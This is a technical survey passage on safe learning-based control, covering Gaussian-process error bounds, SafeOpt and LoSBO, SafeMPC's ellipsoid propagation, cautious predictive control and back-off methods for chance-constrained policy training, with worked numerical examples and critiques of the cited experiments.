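A single bump of height 1 has norm 1, while a function that changes rapidly has a large norm. If $f$ equals 1 at one input and $-1$ at another, its squared norm is at least $2/(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the kernel value between the two inputs. The norm is therefore at least 1.4 for inputs far apart, where $\kappa$ is close to 0, and at least 10 for inputs a fifth of a length scale apart, where $\kappa$ is 0.98.

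Let $B$ be an upper bound on this norm, and suppose the noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, give the factor for an ordinary Gaussian process, which is equivalent to

$$\beta=B+\frac{R}{\sigma_n}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I+G/\sigma_n^2\big)+2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

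Half the logarithm of the determinant is the information gain, which measures how much the data reduce uncertainty about $f$. It is larger for measurements spread over many inputs than for repeated measurements at one. With $R=\sigma_n=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, eleven measurements at a single input give $\beta\approx B+4.0$, so a norm bound of $B=1$ gives the value of 5 used above. Eleven widely spaced measurements give $\beta\approx B+7.7$. Even with no data, the second term is 3.0, so $\beta=2$ is too small for any function with these settings.

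*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) traces how this factor developed. Srinivas and colleagues (2010) proved the first such bound, for bounded noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) extended the bound to a wider class of noise and reduced its constants, but their formula still contains the largest information gain that any choice of inputs could produce, which can be hard to compute. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) replaced this maximum with a determinant computed from the actual data. Results in Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis, which machine-learning researchers had seldom used, already implied a bound that is equally computable, never worse and sometimes slightly tighter.

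Lederer and colleagues (2019) instead treat $f$ as a random draw from the Gaussian-process prior, which removes the need for a norm bound. At any single input, the probability that $f$ lies more than $\beta\sigma$ from $\mu$ is then at most $e^{-\beta^2/2}$. To cover all inputs, one lays a grid of $M$ points over the domain, adds up these probabilities, and allows for how much the functions can change between grid points. Apart from that allowance,

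$$\beta=\sqrt{2\ln(M/\delta)},$$

which is 4.8 for a thousand grid points and $\delta=0.01$, and 6.1 for a million.

However, the probability now covers the choice of $f$ from the prior as well as the noise, whereas an engineer has one particular machine. Fiedler and colleagues reject the approach for hard safety requirements for this reason. The two assumptions also describe different functions. Scampicchio and colleagues note that a draw from the prior generally lies outside the kernel's function space with probability one, so it has no finite norm there.

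### SafeOpt and the unknown norm

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, shows what happens when $\beta$ is wrong. It searches for the input with the highest value of an unknown function, for instance the controller settings that give a robot its best performance. It must never try an input whose value is below a threshold $h$. Starting from inputs known to be safe, it adds a new input $x'$ if some safe input $x$ satisfies

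$$\mu(x)-\beta\sigma(x)-L\,\|x-x'\|\ge h,$$

where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on the slope of $f$. This is a tightened constraint with a margin of $\beta\sigma(x)$ plus an allowance for the distance to $x'$.

SafeOpt has a proof of safety for a valid $\beta$. But Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they know of uses a heuristic instead, such as a constant $\beta$ of 2, 3 or 4. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, an extended abstract on the same work, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) name 2 as the usual choice and conclude that these implementations lose all their theoretical guarantees.

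To see how often $\beta=2$ fails, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with norm 10 from a squared-exponential kernel. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the mean everywhere. On average, the function left this band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate depended heavily on the function. It may also depend on how far the check extended beyond the data. In the preprint, the measurements lie in $[0,1]$ and the bound is checked on $[-2,2]$, but in the journal version, which reports the same counts, the functions are defined on $[0,1]$.

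They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10. Each run had 20 trials, and the threshold was slightly below the function's average value. Besides $\beta=2$, they tested the computed $\beta$ with $\delta=0.01$ and three norm bounds: one too small, one exact and one too large. The last row shows their own algorithm, LoSBO. Performance is the value at the algorithm's estimate of the best input, scaled so that the threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

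| Setting | Runs that did not get started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (exact) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

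The failure rates highlighted in the paper's text, 28.62% and 13.38%, are for the worst of the 100 functions. The averages are much lower, and with a norm bound of 2.5 the average is below the permitted 1%. But the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function individually, so the worst case is the right test, and even the lower rate of 13.38% is more than 13 times the limit.

With the valid bound, the algorithm was safe in all million runs, but in nearly a third of them it could not begin to explore. Doubling the norm bound raised that share to two thirds. An engineer who doesn't know the norm therefore can't just choose a very large bound for it.

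According to Fiedler and colleagues, there is currently no way to derive a numerical upper bound on the norm from realistic engineering knowledge, except in trivial cases. There are many formulas for the norm, but those based on function values at sampled inputs give only lower bounds. The two-point calculation above is an example, since another sample can raise the minimum norm but never lower it. For many common kernels, the norm is also a weighted integral over the function's frequencies, with large weights on high ones. This helps engineers see which functions have large norms, but they rarely know the frequency content of a model error they have yet to measure.

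### Safety from a slope limit

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) removes the Gaussian process from the safety argument. It assumes that the slope of $f$ never exceeds $L$ and that the measurement noise never exceeds $E$. If a trial at $x$ returns $y$, then $f(x)\ge y-E$, and at any other input $f(x')\ge y-E-L\|x-x'\|$. LoSBO adds $x'$ to the safe set when this lower bound is at least the safety threshold $h$. For example, if $h=1$, $y=1.5$, $E=0.1$ and $L=2$, every input within 0.2 of $x$ is safe.

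LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe input to try next, but a poor kernel or a small $\beta$ can now only slow the search. This explains its good performance in the table, where it uses an optimistic $\beta=2$ without risking safety. The safety guarantee is also deterministic.

A known slope limit is a weaker assumption than a known norm. For the squared-exponential kernel above, a function with norm $B$ has a slope of at most $B/\ell$, but a slope limit does not bound the norm. A slope limit is also easier to interpret, because engineers often know how quickly a quantity can respond to a setting. Fiedler and colleagues suggest in the 2025 abstract that physical knowledge or detailed simulation could supply $L$. They advise against estimating it from trials, since each trial would already have to be safe.

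In the LoSBO experiments, $L$ was computed from the true function and increased by 10%, which nobody can do on a real system. The results show that LoSBO works well with a correct $L$, but give little indication of how easily an engineer could find one. An $L$ that is too small invalidates the proof, just as a norm bound that is too small does. Gaussian noise violates the second assumption because it is unbounded. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore enough to find the best safe input, although it never failed to do so in the experiments.

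### Kernel settings fitted to the data

The theorems for a fixed $f$ assume a given kernel. In practice, engineers usually fit the length scale, prior variance and noise variance to data by maximising the probability of the measurements under the Gaussian-process model. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this optimisation can stop at a local optimum and is sensitive to its starting point.

The length scale strongly affects $\sigma$. With one noise-free measurement at a distance of 0.1, $\sigma$ is 0.80 for a length scale of 0.1 but only 0.25 for a length scale of 0.4. Overestimating the length scale by this much therefore shrinks the margin by a factor of about three without any new data. The true function may also lie outside the new kernel's function space, in which case no value of $B$ is valid.

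Fiedler and colleagues tested Matérn kernels with a length scale four times too long, using the computed $\beta$ and the correct norm under the original kernel. Their figures are inconsistent, because they report violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function, whose rate cannot be lower than the average. Both figures are still far above the permitted 1%. Performance hardly changed when they kept the correct length scale but used a squared-exponential kernel, which assumes smoother functions, for Matérn functions. The length scale therefore seems to matter more than the kernel family.

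Capone and colleagues (2022) address this problem with a bound that covers a whole region of plausible kernel settings instead of the single best fit. A simpler practice is to fit the settings once and freeze them, as Jagdt and colleagues do with an initial set of safe data. Freezing them prevents refits from changing the margins during operation. But the kernel still depends on data that are also used in the bound, which the theorem does not account for.

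### Bounds for other kinds of noise

The standard formula for $\beta$ multiplies everything by $\sigma(x)$, including the effect of the noise. Far from the data this is wasteful, because noisy measurements have almost no influence on the prediction there. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, bound the two sources of error separately. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, $\mu(x)=\sum_ih_i(x)y_i$, so

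$$f(x)-\mu(x)=\Big(f(x)-\sum_ih_i(x)f(x_i)\Big)-\sum_ih_i(x)\varepsilon_i.$$

The norm bound limits the first part of the error, which would remain even with perfect measurements. The second part is a weighted sum of the noise, bounded using whatever the engineer knows about the noise distribution. A grid then makes the bound uniform, as in the work of Lederer and colleagues.

The bound depends strongly on what the engineer knows about the noise. With a thousand grid points, a fixed number of measurements and $\delta=0.001$, the paper's formula multiplies the noise by about 5.5 if its tails are known to be no heavier than Gaussian, and by about 1,400 if only the variance is known. The paper acknowledges that this limits the use of the variance-only bound. It suggests giving up uniformity, which weakens the guarantee, or discarding extreme measurements, which requires a bound on the size of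 $f$.

They also test the Gaussian-tail version in a control problem with one state:

$$x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+u_t-1+f(x_t),\qquad f(x)=e^{-x^2}\sin(10x).$$

The controller knows everything except $f$. It must keep the next state at or above $0.05x_t$ with an action of magnitude at most 2.05, and it tightens the state constraint by the error bound. The proportion of 1,000 test states with an admissible action measures the size of the feasible region. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound gives the smallest region. The 2021 bound by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe does slightly better than the new one when data are scarce, by less than 1.1%, but its noise factor grows with the square root of the number of measurements, and the new bound soon does better. After 1,000 measurements, the new bound gives the largest feasible region, and its control costs are close to those of a controller that knows $f$.

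However, the published settings appear to violate the norm assumption. The experiment uses $B=1$, even though the paper defines $f$ itself and its norm can be checked. At $x=\pm0.157$, $f$ equals about $\pm0.976$, and the kernel value between these two points is practically zero, so the squared norm is at least $2\times0.976^2\approx1.9$ and the norm at least 1.38. Including the other peaks raises this lower bound to about 2. All three methods use the same $B$, so the comparison is still informative, but the theorem does not cover the controller as described, and a valid $B$ would make every feasible region smaller.

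Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, avoid probabilities altogether. They consider every function that has a norm of at most $B$ and agrees with the data for some noise sequence within known limits. The largest and smallest values of these functions at $x$ are the tightest bounds that the assumptions allow. If the noise in measurement $j$ is at most $\Gamma_j$, the upper bound still has the form $\mu+\beta\sigma$, with

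$$\beta^2=B^2+\sum_j\frac{\Gamma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2}-y^\top(G+D)^{-1}y.$$

Here the $\sigma_j$ are free parameters that replace the assumed noise level, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of their squares. Any positive values give a valid bound, and optimising them gives the tightest one. A predictive controller can therefore adjust them while it optimises its actions, and the bound is valid even if the optimisation stops early. The noise may be biased, correlated or chosen by an adversary, so the bound covers disturbances such as a steady wind. The engineer still has to know the limits of the noise and the norm.

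Fitting an ordinary Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, which is too slow for large data sets. Jagdt and colleagues replace the kernel with a finite set of sines and cosines at fixed frequencies, so computation time depends mainly on the number of these functions. Their error bound has extra terms for the part of $f$ that these frequencies cannot represent, and for the squared-exponential case they derive an explicit limit on that part, proportional to $B$. In simulations of an inverted pendulum whose assumed mass was slightly wrong, exploration worked about as well with the approximate model as with the full one, and the approximate model's computation time hardly grew with the amount of data.

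They bounded the norm by 20 in each state dimension and describe this as a conservative estimate from noise-free samples of the model error. Such samples can come from a simulator but not from a real pendulum.

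## Carrying the learned error bound forward over a planning horizon

A Gaussian-process model bounds the error of one step from a known state. A plan covers several steps, and after the first one the state is known only to lie within a region. The bound must then hold for every state in that region, and the region can grow with each further step. Scampicchio and colleagues count this propagation of uncertainty as one of the three main challenges of predictive control with Gaussian processes.

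Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) propose SafeMPC, which encloses the possible states at each step in an ellipsoid, in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*. They extend it to reinforcement learning tasks in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. In both papers there is no disturbance, and the true next state is $h(x,u)+g(x,u)$, where $h$ is the engineer's model and $g$ is the model error, which a Gaussian process estimates.

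### From one ellipsoid to the next

An ellipsoid with centre $p$ and shape matrix $Q$ is the set

$$\mathcal E(p,Q)=\{x:(x-p)^\top Q^{-1}(x-p)\le 1\}.$$

In one dimension this is an interval with half-width $\sqrt Q$. The first ellipsoid is the measured state itself, with no width. As in tube methods, the controller applies a planned action $v$ plus a correction $K(x-p)$. Each step of the prediction then has four parts:

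1. Linearise $h$ around the centre and the planned action, which gives matrices $A$ and $B$. The linear model turns the current ellipsoid into a new one with centre $h(p,v)+\mu(p,v)$ and shape $(A+BK)Q(A+BK)^\top$.
2. Bound what the linear model leaves out. If $r$ is the largest distance from $(p,v)$ to any state and action the ellipsoid allows, the remainder in each state coordinate is at most
$$\beta\sigma(p,v)+L_g\,r+\tfrac12L_{\nabla h}\,r^2.$$
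3. Enclose the box with these half-widths in an ellipsoid and add it to the one from part 1.
4. Repeat from the result.

The term $\beta\sigma$ is the Gaussian-process error bound at the centre of the ellipsoid. The true state may be elsewhere in the ellipsoid, so the term $L_gr$, where $L_g$ is a Lipschitz constant of $g$, allows for how much $g$ can change between the centre and the true state. The last term accounts for the curvature of $h$.

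Part 3 adds some slack. The smallest ellipsoid around an $n$-dimensional box extends $\sqrt n$ times as far as the box along each axis, so for a system with four states it doubles the remainder in every coordinate. The sum of two ellipsoids is also not generally an ellipsoid, so the scheme uses a slightly larger one with shape

$$(1+1/c)\,Q_1+(1+c)\,Q_2,$$

which contains the sum for any $c>0$. Choosing $c=\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}Q_1/\operatorname{tr}Q_2}$ minimises the trace of the new shape matrix.

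Take the scalar system again, with a feedback gain of $-0.5$ and $\beta\sigma=0.06$ everywhere. Suppose that $g$ depends only on the state and that its slope is at most 0.2. The half-width $s$ of the interval then follows

$$s_{k+1}=0.5s_k+0.06+0.2s_k=0.7s_k+0.06.$$

The margin is 0.06 after one step, 0.102 after two and 0.131 after three, and it approaches 0.2. The margin in the previous section was only 0.12 with the same $\beta\sigma$. The limit is larger here because this version uses the estimate $\mu$ only at the centre, so it has to treat the entire slope of $g$ as unknown.

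Koller and colleagues therefore add a second version that linearises $\mu$ as well. The slope the model has learned moves into the matrix of part 1, and the remainder becomes

$$\beta\big(\sigma(p,v)+L_\sigma r\big)+\tfrac12\big(L_{\nabla h}+L_{\nabla\mu}\big)r^2.$$

If the learned slope in the scalar example is $-0.2$ and $\sigma$ is constant, the half-width approaches $0.06/0.7\approx0.086$ instead of 0.2. With a learned slope of $+0.2$, it still approaches 0.2 because the error does grow that fast. Another advantage of the second version is that its constants belong to functions the engineer can inspect, whereas $L_g$ belongs to the unknown function.

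### The tightened constraint and the way back

Suppose the state must satisfy $a^\top x\le b$. The largest value of $a^\top x$ over the ellipsoid is $a^\top p+\sqrt{a^\top Qa}$, so the tightened constraint is

$$a^\top p+\sqrt{a^\top Qa}\le b.$$

The square-root term is the margin. For example, if the state is position and velocity and $Q=\operatorname{diag}(0.04,\,0.01)$, the margin for a position limit is 0.2. Input limits have the same form, with $v$ in place of $p$ and $KQK^\top$ in place of $Q$. A constraint set with several flat faces needs one such inequality per face.

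The optimiser computes the margins together with the trajectory, as with the state-dependent tubes of Köhler and colleagues. The feedback gain stays fixed. Optimising it too would give smaller ellipsoids, but Koller and colleagues found this numerically difficult and slow to compute.

The last ellipsoid has to fit inside a safe set, from which a known backup controller keeps the system within its limits. The safe set resembles an ordinary terminal set, but the scheme has no proof of recursive feasibility. If the optimiser finds no new plan, the controller follows the rest of the last one and then switches to the backup controller, so there is always a way back to the safe set.

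This fallback also handles model updates, which would break the usual feasibility proof. A uniform error bound holds after every number of measurements, so it was already valid when the optimiser certified the old plan. The old ellipsoids therefore still contain the true trajectory, and the controller can safely finish the plan.

The guarantee is that all constraints hold at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. This probability does not fall as the run gets longer, because the only random event is whether the error bound holds, and if it does, every step is safe. With a separate Gaussian process for each of $n$ state coordinates, the failure probabilities add up, so Jagdt and colleagues state a guarantee of $1-n\delta$ for their version of SafeMPC. This is 90% for their two-state pendulum with $\delta=0.05$.

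Besides the error bound, the proof requires an exact measurement of the current state, a system without disturbances, and the safe set with its backup controller. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that such a set and controller are hard to find for general systems. A bounded disturbance would be easy to add to the box in part 2, but the safe set would also have to remain valid under that disturbance.

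### A second plan for performance

A short safety plan is poorly suited to optimising long-term performance. A racing driver, for example, can plan an emergency stop without looking nearly as far ahead as they must to choose a line through the next corner. SafeMPC therefore plans two trajectories. The safety plan has $T$ steps and must bring the system back to the safe set. The performance plan has $H$ steps, usually more than $T$, and minimises the predicted cost using any convenient approximation of the uncertainty. The two plans must share their first action, which is the only one the controller applies before planning again.

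Optimising performance first and then choosing the closest safe action, much as the safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger does, is simpler than optimising jointly but can leave the system stuck. In a small example from Koller and colleagues, a system moves along the integers by $-1$, 0 or $+1$ per step and must not go below zero. State $-1$ has a cost of $-2$, state 1 has a cost of $-1$, and all other states have a cost of zero. Starting from 0, optimising performance alone gives the action $-1$. The closest safe action is 0, so the system stays at 0 and the same thing happens at every step. A joint optimiser chooses $+1$ and reaches state 1, the best state it is allowed to enter.

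### Exploring with a pendulum

The first experiments simulate an inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it once it has tilted past a certain angle. The prior model is linear, ignores friction and assumes too small a mass. The Gaussian process starts with 25 measurements from the safe set, and the controller then seeks out states and actions with a large $\sigma$, as long as it can return to that set. Koller and colleagues measure success by how much information the samples give about $g$. They set $\beta=2$ because the theoretical value "can be conservative", but this choice gives up the guarantee, as the previous section showed.

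In one experiment, the controller could choose a new starting state for each of 300 samples. With a one-step safety plan, it could go only one step outside the safe set and soon stopped learning much. Four steps gave the best result. With five, the plan's final ellipsoid was often too large early on, which slowed exploration. Four steps also worked best after 200 iterations in a second experiment, which had no resets. In that experiment, the performance plan improved exploration at every safety horizon except one step.

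The scalar example shows why the best horizon depends on the data. Suppose the safe set is the interval from $-0.3$ to 0.3 and the plan ends at its centre. If $\beta\sigma=0.2$, the half-width is 0.2 after one step and 0.34 after two, so only a one-step plan fits. Once data have reduced $\beta\sigma$ to 0.06, the half-width never exceeds 0.2 and every horizon fits. With $\beta=5$ instead of 2, the same data would give $\beta\sigma=0.15$, and a three-step plan would no longer fit. The optimum of four steps therefore holds for $\beta=2$, and the best plan might well be shorter with a valid $\beta$.

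These experiments provide little evidence about tightened state constraints, because only the input limits and the final safe set restricted the plans. The safe set also came from the true region in which the backup controller works, which an engineer with a real pendulum would not know.

Jagdt and colleagues repeated the pendulum test with a computed uniform bound in place of $\beta=2$. Their controller also explored successfully with a four-step plan, and the trajectories they show stayed within the prescribed region. This indicates that the scheme can explore with a computed bound, although the measurement noise was very small, at most 0.0005 in either state.

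### Cautious predictive control

Hewing and Zeilinger's cautious predictive control (2017) replaces the guaranteed region with an approximate probability distribution. In a common form, the planner carries forward a mean $m$ and a covariance $S$:

$$m_{k+1}=h(m_k,v_k)+\mu(m_k,v_k),\qquad S_{k+1}=FS_kF^\top+\Sigma(m_k,v_k).$$

Here $F$ is the slope of the learned model under feedback and $\Sigma$ is the Gaussian-process variance at the mean. The tightened constraint is

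$$a^\top m_k+q\sqrt{a^\top S_ka}\le b,$$

where $q$ is a quantile of the normal distribution, for example 1.645 for 95%. It looks almost the same as the ellipsoid condition, but $S$ describes a typical spread, whereas $Q$ describes a region that the state cannot leave if the error bound holds.

The approximation makes the margins smaller and the computation simpler, but it weakens the guarantee. Matschek, Bethge and Findeisen (2023) point out in *Safe Machine-Learning-supported Model Predictive Force and Motion Control in Robotics* that the predicted distribution is typically not Gaussian, so the quantile may not correspond to 95%. The covariance formula also ignores the linearisation error, and the probability usually applies to each step separately. Koller and colleagues conclude that such methods often work well in practice but do not guarantee safety in theory.

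Some approximations discard even more. For the performance plan in the 2018 pendulum experiments, Koller and colleagues set $S_{k+1}=\Sigma(m_k,v_k)$, which drops the uncertainty from all earlier steps. This is harmless in those experiments because a separate safety plan protects the system. A margin based on this approximation would allow for no more uncertainty at the tenth step than at the first.

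A controller doesn't need to propagate the error bound if the learned part of the model doesn't affect the next state. Matschek and colleagues study a robot arm that writes on a soft surface. They assume the model of its motion is accurate and use a Gaussian process only to predict the contact force at each position. An error in the predicted force at one step does not change the predicted position at the next, so it cannot accumulate. The margin on the force depends only on the Gaussian process's variance at that position, and the engineer can compute the margin before the robot moves.

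### The cart-pole comparison

Koller and colleagues compared SafeMPC with a cautious controller on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The cart had to travel from position $-2$ to 2.6 without passing the end of the rail at 3 or letting the pole fall. Each controller learned from scratch over eight episodes of 50 steps, and the researchers repeated each experiment six times. SafeMPC used $\beta=2$ and a two-step safety plan. The cost is the total squared distance from the goal in the final episode, averaged over the successful runs.

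| Performance horizon $H$ | Cautious: failed runs | Cautious: cost | SafeMPC: failed runs | SafeMPC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

At the longest horizon, SafeMPC avoided every failure, and its cost was only 7% higher. At the shortest horizon, it was safe but apparently useless. A cart that never moved would have a cost of a little over 1,000, assuming the table omits the factor of 0.1 in the printed cost formula, as the other figures suggest. Without a performance plan, SafeMPC found no reasonable strategy.

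The comparison does not isolate the effect of the Gaussian approximation, because the cautious controller also lacked a safe set to return to and a fallback plan. Koller and colleagues attribute the failures at $H=5$ to ignoring the long-term consequences of an action. At $H=15$, they think the optimiser sometimes found no admissible plan and the controller had no fallback. A cautious controller with the same fallback might have failed much less often.

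The zeros are also imprecise estimates of the failure rate. Each row covers 48 runs (six repetitions of eight episodes). If the runs were independent, a controller with a true failure rate of 6% would still complete all 48 about one time in twenty. The zeros also cannot confirm the theorem, because $\beta=2$ is not a valid bound. They may be partly due to the slack in the ellipsoids.

A longer safety plan did not clearly help in this task. Performance improved steadily from episode to episode with one or two steps, but fluctuated with three or four. Koller and colleagues suspect that longer safety plans allow more aggressive manoeuvres, which then force the controller to fall back and recover more often.

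### The same error at every step

The covariance formula above adds a new variance at each step, which treats the model errors at different steps as independent. This assumption is reasonable for gusts of wind but not for model error, which repeats whenever the system returns to the same state and action.

Suppose a model underestimates a cart's movement by 0.05 at every step, and no feedback corrects it. After ten steps the error is 0.5. If the errors were instead independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, they would partly cancel, and their sum over ten steps would have a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{10}\approx0.16$.

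Treating a constant error as independent across steps can make a stated probability wrong. Suppose the engineer's uncertainty about the constant error is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.05. The accumulated error after ten steps then has a standard deviation of 0.5. A planner that assumes independence would calculate 0.16 instead and choose a 95% margin of $1.645\times0.16\approx0.26$, which the error would exceed with a probability of about 30%, not 5%. Feedback narrows the gap between the two standard deviations, as the table shows.

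| Steps | Same error, no feedback | Independent errors, no feedback | Same error, gain −0.5 | Independent errors, gain −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.075 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.112 | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.158 | 0.100 | 0.058 |

If feedback multiplies the error by a factor $\rho$ between 0 and 1 at each step, the long-run ratio between the two cases is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)}$. This ratio is 1.7 for $\rho=0.5$ and 4.4 for $\rho=0.9$, so the independence assumption is most harmful in systems that correct errors slowly.

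Real model errors usually fall between the two cases. Under the squared-exponential kernel, before any data are observed, the correlation between the errors at two inputs falls from 0.98 when they are a fifth of a length scale apart to 0.14 when they are two length scales apart. A fast manoeuvre through varied states may therefore produce nearly independent errors. The margin matters most when a plan holds the system close to a limit, and the errors are then likely to be strongly correlated because the plan visits almost the same state and action repeatedly.

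The ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues avoid the problem by adding up worst cases, which is valid however the errors depend on each other. In their abstract, they give this as the difference from earlier approaches. But the sets also include error sequences that no smooth function could produce, such as $+0.05$ at one step and $-0.05$ at the next in almost the same place. Suppose a strong gain makes the error follow $e_{t+1}=-0.5e_t+g$, with $|g|\le0.05$. The worst-case margin approaches 0.1, but only an alternating $g$ can produce an error that large. If $g$ stays at 0.05, the error never exceeds 0.05.

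### Planning against sampled functions

A planner can keep the correlation by drawing whole functions from the Gaussian process instead of separate errors. For each sample, it draws a value of $g$ at the first state and action, computes the next state, and adds the drawn value to the data as if it were an exact measurement. It then draws the value at the next state and action from the updated model. All the values along a trajectory therefore belong to one function. If the system has hardly moved, the second value is almost the same as the first, and a constant bias remains constant along the trajectory.

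Repeating this with $M$ functions gives $M$ trajectories for the same plan, and the optimiser must keep all of them within the original constraints. The tightening comes from the spread of the trajectories, so the planner needs neither ellipsoids nor Lipschitz constants. In the example with alternating signs, the planner would not tighten the constraints to allow for errors that a smooth function cannot cause.

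Suppose the true $g$ is drawn from the same distribution as the $M$ sampled functions and the plan is fixed before sampling. Each of the $M+1$ functions is then equally likely to be the only one that makes the plan unsafe, so the probability that all the sampled trajectories are safe and the real one is not is at most $1/(M+1)$. Lowering this bound to 1% takes 99 samples. But the bound no longer applies when an optimiser chooses the plan after seeing the samples, because it can select a plan that is safe for the samples but not for functions that lie between them. The bound also assumes that $g$ is a random draw, which Fiedler and colleagues reject.

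## Training a policy against tightened constraints

The planners in the previous section recalculate their margins at every time step while the system runs. Back-off methods instead set the margin before deployment. They simulate the complete controlled system many times and adjust the margin until enough simulated runs stay within the limits. A reinforcement learning algorithm can train a policy against the tightened constraints, and most versions need no optimisation once the policy is in use.

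Most of this work concerns batch processes such as fermentation, which run for a fixed number of steps. A simulation can therefore cover an entire run, and the methods use neither a terminal set nor a proof of recursive feasibility.

### Back-offs from sampled functions

The technique comes from predictive control. In *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes*, Bradford, Imsland and colleagues (2019) fit a Gaussian process to noisy measurements of a plant and draw whole functions from it. Each function represents one possible plant consistent with the data. They simulate the predictive controller on these plants, with random initial states and disturbances, and adjust the back-offs until the controller meets the joint chance constraint. During operation, the controller plans with the Gaussian-process mean and the fixed back-offs, so it is almost as fast as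 a nominal controller.

The simulations include the controller's own corrections, so the margins don't grow unchecked as they would with open-loop predictions. Bradford and colleagues contrast this with the ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues, which take time to compute online and may be conservative because they rely on Lipschitz constants. The method uses a count of successful simulations in place of a bound that covers every possible error.

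### The training algorithm

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, replace the predictive controller with a neural-network policy. Write each constraint as $g_j(x_t)\le 0$. The policy must satisfy all constraints at all steps of a run with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a policy without back-offs.
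2. Simulate this policy many times. For each constraint and time step, set an initial back-off $b^0_{j,t}$ equal to a high quantile of $g_j(x_t)$ minus its average.
3. Multiply the initial back-offs by a factor $\xi_j$ for each constraint, and train a new policy against the tightened constraints.
4. Simulate the new policy and compute a lower confidence bound on its probability of satisfying all constraints.
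5. Choose new factors and return to step 3, until the lower bound is close to $1-\alpha$.

For example, if a constraint value averages $-0.02$ at some step and its 99th percentile is 0.03, the initial back-off for that step is 0.05.

In step 3, the policy maximises the expected value of

$$J-\lambda\sum_{t}\sum_j\max\big(g_j(x_t)+b_{j,t},\,0\big)^p,$$

where $J$ is the total reward, $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty weight and $p$ is 1 or 2. The training method is a policy gradient, which makes actions more likely if they occurred in runs with an above-average score. Step 5 uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and picks a promising setting to try next.

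The loop is necessary because the spread of the runs depends on the policy. A tube with a fixed feedback gain always responds to disturbances in the same way, but a newly trained policy responds differently from the old one, so the old back-offs may no longer fit. Petsagkourakis and colleagues started each round of training from the previous policy and needed at most 13 rounds in their examples.

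### Why the penalty needs a margin

Tube methods apply the tightened constraint to the nominal trajectory, whereas here the penalty applies to every simulated run. Although these runs already include the random variation, a margin is still useful because, with a finite penalty, the policy can violate the constraint when doing so earns enough reward.

Suppose the policy can choose the average $m$ of a constraint value, the actual value is $m$ plus random noise, and each unit of $m$ earns one unit of reward. With $p=1$, the policy maximises

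$$m-\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\max(m+\text{noise}+b,\,0)\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $P(m+\text{noise}+b>0)=1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=2$ and no back-off, the best policy violates the constraint half the time. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, a back-off of $2.33\,\sigma$ reduces this to 1%, and this equals the initial back-off from step 2, the 99% quantile minus the average. With $\lambda=10$, the penalty alone keeps the average $1.28\,\sigma$ below the limit, so a back-off of about $1.05\,\sigma$ achieves the same 1%, and the factor $\xi$ should be 0.45.

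The back-off thus makes up for whatever the penalty fails to enforce. Its correct size depends on the uncertainty, the penalty weight, the reward and how well the training went. No formula for error propagation would give this size, so the algorithm has to find it by trial.

### Counting successful runs

Step 4 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which turns a number of successes into a statement about the underlying probability. Suppose $k$ of $S$ independent runs satisfy all constraints. The lower bound at confidence $1-\varepsilon$ is the success probability at which $k$ or more successes would occur with probability $\varepsilon$. If all $S$ runs succeed, the bound is simply

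$$p_{\text{low}}=\varepsilon^{1/S}.$$

The number of runs needed without a single violation follows directly:

| Required probability of satisfaction | Runs at 95% confidence | Runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The bound holds for any system and any policy, as long as the runs are independent and played no part in selecting the policy.

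### Learned constraint functions

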